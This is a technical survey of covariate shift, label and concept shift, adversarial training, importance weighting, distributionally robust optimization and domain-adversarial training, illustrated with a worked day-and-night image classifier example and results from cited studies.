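# Adversarial transfer learning under covariate shift

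## Covariate shift, adversarial inputs and transfer learning

Developers train a machine-learning model on inputs labeled with the right answers, such as photographs labeled with the names of the objects in them, adjusting the model until its answers mostly match the labels. The inputs it receives in use often come from a different probability distribution than the training examples, although standard theory assumes the two distributions are the same. For example, the wording of spam changes from year to year, and the lenses of traffic cameras slowly degrade. Sometimes the change is deliberate, because someone chooses inputs to make the model fail.

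Covariate shift is the simplest formal description of such a change. Research on adversarial examples deals with deliberate changes, and research on transfer learning deals with reusing a trained model on new data or for a new purpose. The three subjects overlap, but some terms, especially "adversarial", mean different things in each.

### How a distribution can change

Write x for an input and y for its correct answer, or label. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of every pair, and it always splits into two factors:

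p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x)

The factor p(x) describes how often each input occurs, and p(y|x) describes how the labels depend on the inputs. Training data come from a source distribution P, and deployment inputs come from a target distribution Q. Under covariate shift, p(x) differs between P and Q while p(y|x) stays the same. "Covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable. In the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009), Amos Storkey traces the name "covariate shift" to a 2000 paper by Hidetoshi Shimodaira and illustrates the idea with smoking. In his example, x is a person's recent smoking habits and y is whether that person has lung cancer five years later. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke heavily but not the risk that goes with a given habit.

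In the smoking example, two people with identical habits can have different outcomes, so p(y|x) can give more than one label a nonzero probability. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) therefore treats the label as a random draw given x. Earlier theories often assumed one fixed label per input, which cannot account for labelling mistakes or hidden causes.

Label shift, also called prior probability shift, uses the other factorization of the joint distribution, p(y) p(x|y). The proportions of the labels change, but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of a disease whose prevalence changes although infected people still have the same features. The change in prevalence alters p(y|x). Suppose that 80% of infected people and 10% of healthy people cough. If 1% of the population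 is infected, a person with a cough has about a 7.5% probability of being infected. At 20% prevalence, the probability is about 67%.

Concept shift is a change in p(y|x) that comes from a change in what the labels mean. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of soft drinks in the United States, where the same drink has different names in different regions.

Theory needs some restriction of this sort. If a distribution may change in any way, the labels "cat" and "dog" might be swapped while the pictures stay the same, and a learner given only the new pictures, without labels, could not detect the change. Which restriction is reasonable depends largely on the direction of causation. Covariate shift is the natural assumption where x causes y, as smoking causes cancer, and label shift is the natural assumption where y causes x, as diseases cause symptoms.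 Both can hold at once if the input completely determines the label. For example, adding photographs of dogs to a collection does not change which photographs show cats.

Real cases can be harder to categorize. *Environment and Distribution Shift* also describes a start-up that wanted to build a blood test for a disease of older men. It had blood from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it used university students as the healthy group. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, none of which would help much with real patients. The textbook calls this extreme covariate shift. But p(y|x) probably changed too, unless the blood sample alone determines the diagnosis, because nearly every older man in the start-up's data was ill and many older men in a clinic are not.

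### An example with day and night pictures

Take a classifier that names the objects in photographs. It errs on 2% of day pictures and on 20% of night pictures. Its overall error is an average of those two rates, weighted by how common each kind of picture is. If 90% of the pictures show daytime scenes, the error is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 1.8% + 2% = 3.8%

If only 10% do, it is

0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 20% = 0.2% + 18% = 18.2%

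The error has grown almost fivefold, although the model and the pictures' correct labels have not changed. A developer who measured 3.8% on a test set with the first mixture measured correctly, but the error depends on both the model and the mixture, and the mixture has since changed.

*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists changes like this one separately as sub-population shift, in which the data come from several groups and the proportions of the groups change. Such a change is also a covariate shift as long as p(y|x) stays the same. Here p(y|x) could change only for pictures that might belong to either group, such as those taken at dusk, and only if the labels for such pictures differed between the two groups.

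Night pictures are nine times as common after the change as before, and day pictures one ninth as common. Reweighting methods try to estimate these density ratios, Q(x)/P(x). The harm comes entirely from the uneven error rates. If the classifier had erred on 5% of both kinds, its overall error would have stayed at 5% for any mixture of day and night. Storkey makes this point more generally in the volume edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues: the correct prediction for a given x does not depend on how common x is, so a model that has p(y|x) right everywhere needs no correction. Models that are too simple for the data, or that saw too few night pictures, are at risk.

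### Transfer learning

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the task stays the same. Transfer learning is broader, because the task may change too. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) defines it as any method that uses information from one task to solve another better. In computer vision, the usual starting point is a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The new task might be to tell models of aircraft apart, with far fewer labelled pictures to learn from.

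Developers usually do transfer learning in one of two ways. In fixed-feature transfer, they freeze the pretrained network and use the outputs of its second-to-last layer as features for each new image. They then train a simple classifier, often a linear one, on these features to perform the new task. In full fine-tuning, they start from the pretrained weights and update all of them by training on the new task.

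Full fine-tuning takes more computation and usually gives higher accuracy, but the gain depends on the task. With ordinary ImageNet networks, Salman and colleagues measured 38.5% accuracy on aircraft with fixed features and 86.2% after full fine-tuning, compared with 91.9% and 94.4% on cat and dog breeds. ImageNet features evidently contain most of the information needed to distinguish the breeds, but much less of what is needed to distinguish aircraft.

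### Training against an attacker

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has chosen or altered so that a model gets it wrong. With images the alteration can be too small for a person to see. Adversarial training, the best-known defence, changes the goal of training itself. Let θ stand for the model's weights and L(θ, x, y) for the loss, a number that is large when the model's answer on x is far from y. Ordinary training looks for weights with a small average loss over the source distribution:

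minimize over θ: E[ L(θ, x, y) ]

where E is the average over pairs (x, y) from P. Adversarial training puts an attack inside the average:

minimize over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the attacker's change to the input, and ε is a limit on its size. The limit and the measure of size together define the threat model, which is what the attacker is allowed to do. Under the common ℓ∞ measure with ε = 8/255, each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8. The ℓ2 measure instead limits the overall length of the change, so the attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels.

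In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave the method this form and showed how to apply it to large networks. No known method computes the inner maximum exactly and quickly, so they approximated it with projected gradient descent. The procedure starts from a random point within the allowed range around a training picture. It computes which way to change each pixel to raise the loss, takes a small step that way, and moves any pixel that has left the allowed range back to its edge. Training then updates the weights on the altered picture, with the original label. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, they took seven such steps of size 2 within a limit of 8.

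The formula keeps y fixed as x changes, which is valid only if no allowed change alters the correct answer. That assumption is safe for small ε but clearly fails for large ε. As Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who can change every pixel by more than half the pixel range can turn any picture into a uniform grey square.

Researchers report two accuracies for a model trained this way. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered inputs, and robust accuracy is accuracy when an attacker may alter each input within the threat model. In practice, researchers estimate robust accuracy by running a particular attack, and a better attack can only lower the estimate. One CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty. This robustness came with lower clean accuracy, 87.3% compared with 95.2% for the same architecture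 with ordinary training.

Clean and robust accuracy have both risen since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from 2018 to 2024 with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the 8/255 limit had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. The best ordinary model had 99.5% clean accuracy, so a gap remains, and it is larger on harder data. Compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture, the robust ones lost an average of 7.6 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. About half of those comparisons use a related architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With only the exact matches, the average loss on CIFAR-100 is 14.0 points.

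### Three meanings of "adversarial"

The attacker in the formula above represents a real person who might alter inputs one at a time once the model is in use. Two other kinds of adversary appear in the literature on distribution shift, but neither represents someone who wants to harm the model.

One kind of adversary is a second neural network, often called a discriminator. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) train a network on labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q. A shared part of the network turns each input into features. One branch uses those features to predict the label, and another, the domain classifier, uses them to predict whether the input came from P or Q. Training adjusts the shared part to make the label predictor's loss small and the domain classifier's loss large, so that the features contain as little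 information as possible about where the input came from. The domain classifier is used only during training, and at test time the network predicts labels for inputs drawn from Q. Domain-adversarial training is therefore a different procedure from adversarial training, and using one does not necessarily give a network the benefits of the other.

The other adversary is an imagined opponent who picks the conditions of the test. A designer who does not know what the target distribution will be can list the possibilities and prepare for the worst of them. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) does this with whole distributions. In the form that Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, give for it, the maximum stands outside the average:

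minimize over θ: max over Q in a stated set of E_Q[ L(θ, x, y) ]

where E_Q is the average over pairs from Q. With the day and night pictures, such an opponent would choose the share of night pictures and leave every picture as it is. If the set allows at most half to be night pictures, the worst error is 11%. With no limit the opponent chooses nothing but night, and the error is 20%. An attacker with a budget of ε might do far more damage with the original mixture, by spoiling day pictures that the classifier would otherwise get right.

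These categories sometimes overlap. "An Adversarial View of Covariate Shift", another chapter in the volume edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, describes spam filtering as a two-player game. Amir Globerson and colleagues train a filter against an opponent who may delete a fixed number of features from each message, choosing those whose loss hurts the filter most. They recommend this method even where no real adversary exists, because the resulting filter will not rely too heavily on any single word. The opponent is imaginary, as in DRO, but it alters each message separately, as in adversarial training, and the maximum appears in the same place in the formula as it does in adversarial training. Despite the chapter's title, it remains a separate question whether a real attacker's inputs satisfy the definition of covariate shift.

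## Reweighting the training data and preparing for the worst distribution

Developers who know what inputs a model will receive in use can make the training data resemble those inputs by giving some examples more weight. Without that knowledge, they can use distributionally robust optimization (DRO) to prepare for the worst-case distribution. The mathematics of both approaches is clear for simple models, but their results in large neural networks are mixed.

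### Importance weighting

The aim is a small average loss over the target distribution Q, but the labelled examples come from the source distribution P. Under covariate shift, one average can be converted into the other. For inputs with a countable number of values, the target loss is a sum over all pairs of input and label:

E_Q[ L(θ, x, y) ] = Σ Q(x) p(y|x) L(θ, x, y)

Multiplying and dividing each term by P(x) gives

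Σ P(x) p(y|x) × [Q(x)/P(x)] × L(θ, x, y) = E_P[ w(x) L(θ, x, y) ], where w(x) = Q(x)/P(x)

The target loss equals the source loss with each example weighted by its density ratio. This works because p(y|x) is the same under P and Q. Otherwise, the weight would also have to include the change in p(y|x). For continuous inputs, integrals replace the sums.

In practice a developer has n labelled examples and minimizes the average of w(x) L(θ, x, y) over them. For any given model this weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the target loss, as *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) explains, while the ordinary average is biased. Shimodaira analysed the method in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), which gave covariate shift its name.

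Take 1,000 labelled pictures from the day and night example, 900 of day and 100 of night, and suppose that only 10% of the pictures in use will show daytime scenes. The weights are 1/9 for day and 9 for night. The classifier gets 18 of the day pictures and 20 of the night pictures wrong, so the weighted error is

(18 × 1/9 + 20 × 9) / 1,000 = 182 / 1,000 = 18.2%

This is the correct target error, and the developer did not need to label any target pictures to find it.

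### Estimating the density ratio

Developers seldom know P(x) or Q(x), so they have to estimate the ratio from the training inputs and a batch of unlabelled inputs from deployment. One way is to estimate the two densities separately and divide. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues (2007) call this approach naive in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*. Densities are hard to estimate when inputs have many features, and where P(x) is close to zero, a small error in estimating it causes a large error in the ratio.

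Other methods estimate the ratio directly. Wen (2013) describes several in a master's thesis, *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions*. Sugiyama and colleagues' method builds w(x) from bell-shaped functions and adjusts their heights to bring w(x)P(x) as close as possible to Q(x). It measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average over Q of the logarithm of the ratio of Q(x) to w(x)P(x). Kernel mean matching instead looks for weights that make the weighted averages of many features in the training data equal to their averages in the target data.

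An ordinary classifier can also do the job. Liu and Ziebart (2017), in *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views*, train a logistic regression to predict whether an input came from the source or the target. If the pool contains equal numbers of both, Bayes' rule gives

Q(x)/P(x) = Pr(target | x) / Pr(source | x)

A pool of 1,000 source and 1,000 target pictures would contain 1,000 night pictures, 900 of them from the target. The ratio for night pictures is therefore 0.9/0.1 = 9.

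All these methods fix the weights before the model learns anything about the task. Wen points out that a mislabelled training example close to the target inputs will therefore get a large weight, although the model would do better to ignore it.

### When weighting helps

Weighting is useful when the model class is misspecified, meaning that no model in it can fit the truth everywhere. The weights then influence where the model makes its errors. If the class does contain the right model, ordinary training finds it given enough data, and weighting only adds noise.

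Wen illustrates this with a straight line fitted to noisy data. The inputs are normally distributed, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5 in the source and mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3 in the target. The unweighted fit also works well on the target when the truth is the line y = x + 1, but not when it is the cubic curve y = x³ − x + 1. In the cubic case, with unlimited data, the best line is 0.75 + 0.5x for the source and 1 − 0.73x for the target. On target inputs, the mean squared distance from the true curve is about 0.20 for the source line and 0.004 for the target line. Importance weighting would find the target line from source data alone.

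Almost every model of real data is misspecified to some degree. *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions* (Wen, Yu and Greiner, 2014) gives a test for whether the misspecification matters for the shifts that might occur. The test is based on a game in which a learner chooses a model and an opponent chooses weights for the examples to maximize the weighted loss. The weights must average 1, and they vary smoothly with the input because the opponent builds them from a limited set of functions. A model is dominant if no other model in the class has a lower loss under any of the allowed weightings. Wen and colleagues prove that if a dominant model exists, the model from ordinary training is also dominant under mild conditions, so no correction is necessary.

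To apply the test, a developer trains an ordinary model and another that plays the game, then compares their losses against the opponent. If the ordinary model does clearly worse, no dominant model exists and weighting may help. Wen and colleagues tried this with linear models on ten small datasets and found a significant difference on only two, one on liver disorders and the other on cars' fuel consumption. On both, weighting lowered the loss on shifted test data. On datasets that a linear model already fitted well, weighting brought no significant improvement and sometimes increased the loss. The significant differences disappeared when they used more flexible models, so changing the model was an alternative to weighting the data.

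### Effective sample size and overlap

A weighted average depends mostly on the examples with large weights. Among the 1,000 pictures, one more mistake on a night picture raises the estimated target error by 0.9 percentage points, and one more mistake on a day picture raises it by about 0.01 points. Statisticians summarize this loss of information as an effective sample size, roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise estimate:

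effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size here is 1,000² / (900 × 1/81 + 100 × 81) = 1,000,000 / 8,111, or about 123. The estimate of 18.2% therefore has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The standard error would have been 1.2 points if the developer had labelled 1,000 target pictures instead.

In large samples the effective sample size is close to n divided by E_P[w(x)²], the average squared density ratio. As Liu and Ziebart note, the known guarantees for importance weighting with limited data require this average to be finite, and often it is not. Even a finite average can be very large. If P and Q are normal distributions with the same standard deviation and different means, the density ratio has no upper limit, but its average square is finite and equals e^(d²), where d is the distance between the means in standard deviations.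 With 1,000 examples, the effective sample size is 368 at a distance of one standard deviation, 18 at two, and less than one at three.

Features unrelated to the labels make this worse. Suppose the camera brand changes as strongly as the time of day, but independently of it, and has no effect on the classifier's errors. Weighting by both features multiplies the two average squared ratios, which reduces the effective sample size from 123 to 15. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) analyses the trade-off between the bias from ignoring a relevant shift and the increase in expected loss from weighting for an irrelevant one. Its method therefore computes the weights from a learned summary of the input, which ideally leaves out features like the camera brand.

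Shimodaira studied another remedy, which is to soften the weights by raising them to a power between 0 and 1. This reduces the variance but introduces a bias. With a power of one half, the weights in the picture example become 1/3 and 3, and the effective sample size rises to 360. But the weighted error is then 11%, the error for an equal mixture of day and night, while the true target error is 18.2%.

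No choice of weights helps when overlap fails. If the training data contain no night pictures, P(x) is zero for those pictures and the ratio is undefined. The weighted average then covers only the day pictures, which are 10% of the target, and contains no information about the other 90%.

### A classifier that becomes less certain far from its training data

*Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias* (Liu and Ziebart, 2014) proposed a method that makes fewer assumptions about regions with little training data. It still treats the target inputs as known. The learner chooses a probability for each label given each input. An opponent then chooses the true label probabilities to maximize the learner's loss on the target, but these must agree with the training data on certain averages, such as the average product of each feature with the label. The loss is log loss, the negative logarithm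 of the probability that the learner gave to the correct label.

In the solution of this game, both players choose the same probabilities. As Rezaei, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift*, describe it, the learner makes the most uncertain predictions on the target that are consistent with the source averages. They have the form

predicted probability of y given x ∝ exp( [P(x)/Q(x)] × θ·φ(x, y) )

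where φ(x, y) is the list of features that the averages cover and θ holds the learned weights. The density ratio is upside down compared with importance weighting. It multiplies the model's score, so the prediction approaches a uniform guess where training data are relatively rare. Suppose that there are two possible labels and their scores differ by 2. With a ratio of 1, the model gives the better label a probability of 88%. For a night picture in the example above, P(x)/Q(x) is 1/9 and the probability is 56%. If the training data contained no night pictures, it would be 50%, so the prediction stays defined without overlap.

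This caution can be excessive when inputs have many features, because source and target then often look so different that nearly every prediction is close to uniform. In their 2017 paper, Liu and Ziebart let the user state how far each group of features should generalize. The result is the original method if all features generalize only to the source distribution, and importance weighting if they all generalize fully to the target. The paper also extends the game to other losses, including the 0-1 loss, which counts mistakes.

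To test the version for 0-1 loss, Liu and Ziebart drew biased training and test samples of 100 examples each from four small datasets, 30 times per dataset. This version was 1.2 to 4.6 percentage points more accurate than a similar game that ignores the shift, though the difference was not significant on one dataset. Their results with log loss were more mixed. On a spam dataset, the original robust method had a loss of 1.80, importance weighting had 0.97, and the new version, which let some features generalize, had the lowest at 0.85.

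The differences were greatest in a test on translated documents. Liu and Ziebart trained on the English and French versions of documents and tested on German and French versions. Ordinary logistic regression had a log loss of 11.04 and importance weighting had 10.39, both worse than random guessing. The original robust method had 2.44, mainly because it gave every answer nearly the same probability, and the new version had 1.88.

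### Distributionally robust optimization

Liu and Ziebart's opponent chooses labels for known target inputs, whereas the opponent in distributionally robust optimization (DRO) chooses the target distribution itself. It chooses from a set of distributions called the uncertainty set, which largely determines what kind of robustness the model gets.

A simple uncertainty set contains every distribution whose density ratio is at most some number L. Suppose that each input has one correct label and that a model has an error of e on the source. The opponent wants as many of the misclassified inputs as possible, but can make each at most L times as common. The worst error is therefore

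min(1, L × e)

For the classifier with 3.8% error, L = 9 gives a worst error of 34.2%. At about L = 26, the worst error reaches 100% because the opponent can fill the whole distribution with the 3.8% of inputs the model gets wrong. The change from mostly day to mostly night has a largest density ratio of 9 but leads to an error of only 18.2%, since it makes all night pictures more common, including those the model gets right. If labels are partly random, L × e is still an upper limit on the error.

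For losses other than a count of mistakes, the worst-case loss under this set is the average over the 1/L of the data with the highest loss. This is called the conditional value at risk, and Liu and colleagues list it among the standard forms of DRO.

Divergence balls limit the total change instead of the largest ratio. They contain all distributions within a given divergence of P, which may be the KL divergence or the χ² divergence, the average over P of (Q(x)/P(x) − 1)². Here too the opponent's best choice is to make all the errors more common by the same factor. Raising the error from e to q costs a χ² divergence of (q − e)² / (e(1 − e)), so with a budget of ρ the worst error is

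e + √(ρ e(1 − e))

as long as this is below 1.

In group DRO, the developer uses knowledge about the data to divide the examples into groups. The opponent may choose any mixture of the groups but cannot change their contents. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the largest one. The opponent therefore always picks a single group, as *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) notes, and training minimizes the loss of the worst group. That paper groups patients by the combination of medical tests their doctors ordered, and the mixture may change as clinical practice does.

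The next table compares these sets for the same classifier. Both balls and the limit on the ratio are just large enough to include the change from 90% day to 90% night.

| Uncertainty set | What the opponent may choose | Worst error |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | Any mixture of day and night | 20% |
| Bounded density ratio | Any distribution with a ratio of at most 9 | 34.2% |
| χ² ball | Any distribution within a χ² divergence of 7.11 | about 55% |
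| KL ball | Any distribution within a KL divergence of 1.76 | about 72% |

A developer who worries only about changes in the time of day would be far too pessimistic if they used a KL ball. But the figure for groups is reliable only if the groups capture the change that actually happens.

For the bounded ratio and both divergence balls, the worst error depends only on e and never falls when e rises. The model with the lowest ordinary error therefore also has the lowest worst-case error, so DRO gives no benefit if the goal is to minimize the error rate. DRO can still change the outcome in practice, because networks train on smoother losses. With group DRO, the model with the lowest ordinary error may not have the lowest worst-case error. For example, a second classifier with errors of 3% by day and 15% by night has a higher overall source error (4.2%) than the first one but a lower worst-group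 error.

Groups may also differ in p(y|x), so group DRO can deal with more than covariate shift. *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to the case where developers have unlabelled target inputs. The opponent cannot change those inputs and can only mix the sources' label distributions p(y|x). In a simulation where the first of two sources supplied between 10% and 90% of the training data, the new method had a lower worst-case loss at every share than group DRO or training on the pooled data. This was almost inevitable, because the comparison used the loss that the new method minimizes. The more informative result is that the loss of pooled training depended on the shares, while the losses of both DRO methods stayed stable.

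### Moving the inputs

The sets with a bounded ratio and the sets made of groups let the opponent change how common existing inputs are, but not add inputs that P cannot produce. Wasserstein balls allow such inputs because Wasserstein distance is based on how far inputs have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

The version that leads to adversarial training is the ∞-Wasserstein distance. It is the smallest distance r such that P can be turned into Q by moving every input by at most r. Each input keeps its label as it moves. For a ball of radius ε, the worst loss is then exactly the quantity that adversarial training minimizes:

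max over Q within distance ε of P: E_Q[ L(θ, x, y) ] = E_P[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The proof has two steps. Take any distribution Q in the ball. Each of its examples comes from a source example (x, y) whose input has moved by at most ε, so its loss is at most the maximum over δ for that example. Averaging over all examples shows that the left side cannot exceed the right. For the other direction, move each source input to the point within ε where its loss is largest. The resulting distribution lies in the ball, and its average loss is the right side. The two sides are therefore equal. (The argument assumes that the loss is continuous in x, so that a largest value exists.)

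Adversarial training is therefore a kind of DRO, although its formula has the maximum inside the average. The maximum can go inside because the limit applies to each example separately, so the opponent can move each one independently. Under the more common 1-Wasserstein distance, the limit applies to the average movement, so an opponent with the same ε could leave 90% of the examples alone and move the other 10% ten times as far.

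The identity holds whether or not a label is still correct after its input is perturbed. It also shows why importance weighting does not defend against this adversary. The perturbed inputs may have zero density under P, in which case their density ratio is undefined. Conversely, training against small perturbations does not prepare a model for a change in the mixture, since changing each colour value by at most 8/255 cannot turn a day picture into a night picture.

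### Results in large networks

Large networks can usually fit every example in their training data. The loss on each example then approaches zero, and so do the worst group's training loss and any weighted sum of the losses. Once a network fits all the night pictures in its training data, giving them more weight hardly changes what it learns, even though it may still get many new night pictures wrong.

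Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, found that the effect of weighting faded as networks were trained to tell cats from dogs. The networks trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures of each animal, with one class given up to 128 times the weight of the other. Early in training, networks with more weight on dogs classified more pictures as dogs. By about epoch 230 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), all the networks classified about half of the test pictures as dogs. A penalty on large network weights partly preserved the effect, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not.

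Vo also tested covariate shift by combining cats and dogs into one class and cars and trucks into another, then changing the proportions within each class at test time. Weighting made almost no difference, but all the networks, including one trained without any shift, had about 50% accuracy. That is chance level for two classes, so the experiment could not have detected a benefit from weighting.

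Weighting does change how quickly a network learns about rare examples. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of two others. Without weights, the network learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40, but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it improved evenly on all four and had learned the distinctions by about step 70. They prove, for a simplified model, that the time needed to learn a distinction depends on how common the classes are, and that weighting evens out these times without changing the final result. Weighting can therefore help a developer who stops training early. The experiment dealt with rare classes, not a change in p(x), but the reasoning about fitting every example applies to both.

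Developers can also avoid the problem by retraining only the last layer. This leaves far fewer weights to adjust, so the model often cannot fit every example and the choice of example weights matters again. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied this for two classes of unequal size. Let π be the rare class's share of the examples, r the ratio of common to rare examples, and δ the number of features divided by the number of examples. For squared loss and normally distributed features, they find that the weight that makes the two error rates equal is

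r + (r − 1) × δ / (2π − δ)

With very many examples, δ is close to zero and the weight is r, as in the classical theory. But with 512 features, 2,560 examples and a rare class that makes up 20% of the examples, r is 4, δ is 0.2 and the correct weight is 7. With fewer than 1,280 examples, no finite weight makes the errors equal. In experiments on photographs of faces, using a network called ResNet34, the rare class likewise needed more weight when there were fewer examples for retraining.

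Comparisons on larger benchmarks have often been discouraging. *Contextures* (2025) reports that reweighting and DRO overfit easily and usually need early stopping or much stronger regularization than plain training. It also cites a large earlier study in which reweighting was no better than plain training on most real datasets. That study attributed earlier successes to poorly tuned baselines.

*Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) shows how much the baseline matters, reporting worst-group accuracy on nine datasets. A stronger version of plain training beat the standard one on seven of them, though on one by only 0.1 points. It raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 77.9% on one dataset and from 41.7% to 75.6% on another. But plain training was not the best method overall. On the first of these two datasets, combining a plainly trained network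 with an ensemble of simple classifiers reached 91.0%.

Group DRO also requires a group label for each training example. Some methods try to do without these labels. One, Just Train Twice, described by Liu and colleagues, first trains a simple model and then gives more weight to the examples it got wrong. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested Group DRO and last-layer retraining on image tasks with little data and very small minority groups. The study ran each method that needs group labels twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from an automated tool.

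Methods that use explanations of the model's decisions generally did better than either. The most consistent one adds altered pictures to the training data, so that a misleading feature such as a watermark no longer predicts the label. The automated tool struggled with small groups and complex features. The validation data also contained too few minority examples for the researchers to reliably choose settings for any of the methods. One limitation is that they applied Group DRO to an already biased model, while developers normally use it from the start of training.

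Researchers have also applied DRO to language models, where the groups can be sources of text or types of problem. The DoReMi method looks for a good mixture of training text by repeatedly giving more weight to the sources on which a model is furthest behind a reference model. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) points out that, because training usually uses each text only once, finding a stable mixture may require going through much of the data first. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups problems by difficulty, so that the many easy ones do not dominate training.

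DRO can also help choose a prompt for a model whose parameters stay fixed. *DRO-InstructZero* (2025) searches for the instruction that works best on the worst distribution in a KL ball. It reached 80% accuracy on unscrambling words and 99% on classifying sentiment, up from 67% and 93% with a search for the best average performance. Because it selects among instructions instead of fitting a network to its training examples, it avoids the main reason example weights lose their effect in large networks.

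## Using unlabelled deployment data to align features

Importance weighting fails without overlap, and in practice there may be no overlap at all. Wu, Winston and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, give the example of training on product pictures with white backgrounds and then classifying photographs of the same products in ordinary surroundings. None of the deployment photographs could have appeared in the training data.

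In unsupervised domain adaptation, the developer has labelled examples from the source distribution P and unlabelled inputs from the target distribution Q. Domain adaptation methods often change the features instead of weighting examples. They look for features whose distribution is the same for source and target inputs, in the hope that a classifier that works on the source will also work on the target.

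### A bound on the target error

The theory behind these methods is an upper limit on the target error. Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved the first version in 2006, and Yishay Mansour and colleagues extended it to other losses in 2009. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, gives a modern form. Let h be the trained classifier, F a class of classifiers to compare it with, and err_P and err_Q the error rates on source and target. Then

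err_Q(h) ≤ err_P(h) + disc + λ

where

disc = max over f in F of ( Pr_Q[h(x) ≠ f(x)] − Pr_P[h(x) ≠ f(x)] )

λ = min over f in F of ( err_P(f) + err_Q(f) )

The discrepancy, disc, measures how much more often h can disagree with some other classifier on the target than on the source. The joint error, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error rates that a single classifier can achieve.

To prove the bound, let f* be the classifier that achieves λ. If h gets a target input wrong, then either f* gets it wrong too or h and f* disagree, so err_Q(h) is at most err_Q(f*) plus their rate of disagreement on the target. By the definition of disc, that rate is at most their rate of disagreement on the source plus disc. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most err_P(h) + err_P(f*). Combining these inequalities gives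 the bound.

A developer can estimate the source error from labelled source examples and the discrepancy from unlabelled inputs from both distributions, although Stavropoulos notes that computing the discrepancy can be intractable even for simple classes of classifiers. But λ depends on the target labels, which the developer doesn't have. In the earlier example of swapped "cat" and "dog" labels, the source error and the discrepancy could both be zero, but every classifier's source and target error rates would add up to 1, so λ would be 1 and the bound would be useless.

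The original version of the bound uses a discrepancy that does not depend on h. Researchers often approximate this discrepancy by training another classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If that classifier's error rate is ε, the approximation, called the proxy distance, is 2(1 − 2ε). It is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. In the day and night example, a classifier that labels every day picture "source" and every night picture "target" is wrong 10% of the time, which gives a proxy distance of 1.6.

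### Domain-adversarial training

Domain-adversarial training tries to reduce the first two terms of the bound together. The network has the three parts described earlier: a shared feature extractor, a label head and a discriminator. Ganin and colleagues trained their image networks on batches of 128 inputs, half from each distribution. The label loss L_y covers only the source half, because the other half has no labels, and the domain loss L_d covers the whole batch. Each batch leads to three updates, where μ is the step size:

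- **Label head:** θ_y ← θ_y − μ ∂L_y/∂θ_y. The head gets better at classifying source inputs from the current features.
- **Discriminator:** θ_d ← θ_d − μ ∂L_d/∂θ_d. The discriminator gets better at telling the two distributions apart.
- **Feature extractor:** θ_f ← θ_f − μ (∂L_y/∂θ_f − α ∂L_d/∂θ_f). The features become more useful to the label head and less useful to the discriminator.

Only the minus sign in front of α is unusual. Ordinary training would add the two gradients, which would help the discriminator by making the features differ more across the distributions. Ganin and colleagues implement the minus sign with a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the discriminator, which passes the features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −1 on its way back. Standard training software can then run all three updates at once.

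The weight α rises from 0 towards 1 during training, reaching about 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 after half. It starts at 0 because an untrained discriminator gives a noisy signal. For the theory to apply, the discriminator must be at least as flexible as the label head. Otherwise it could fail to distinguish training features from deployment features that still differ in ways that affect the labels.

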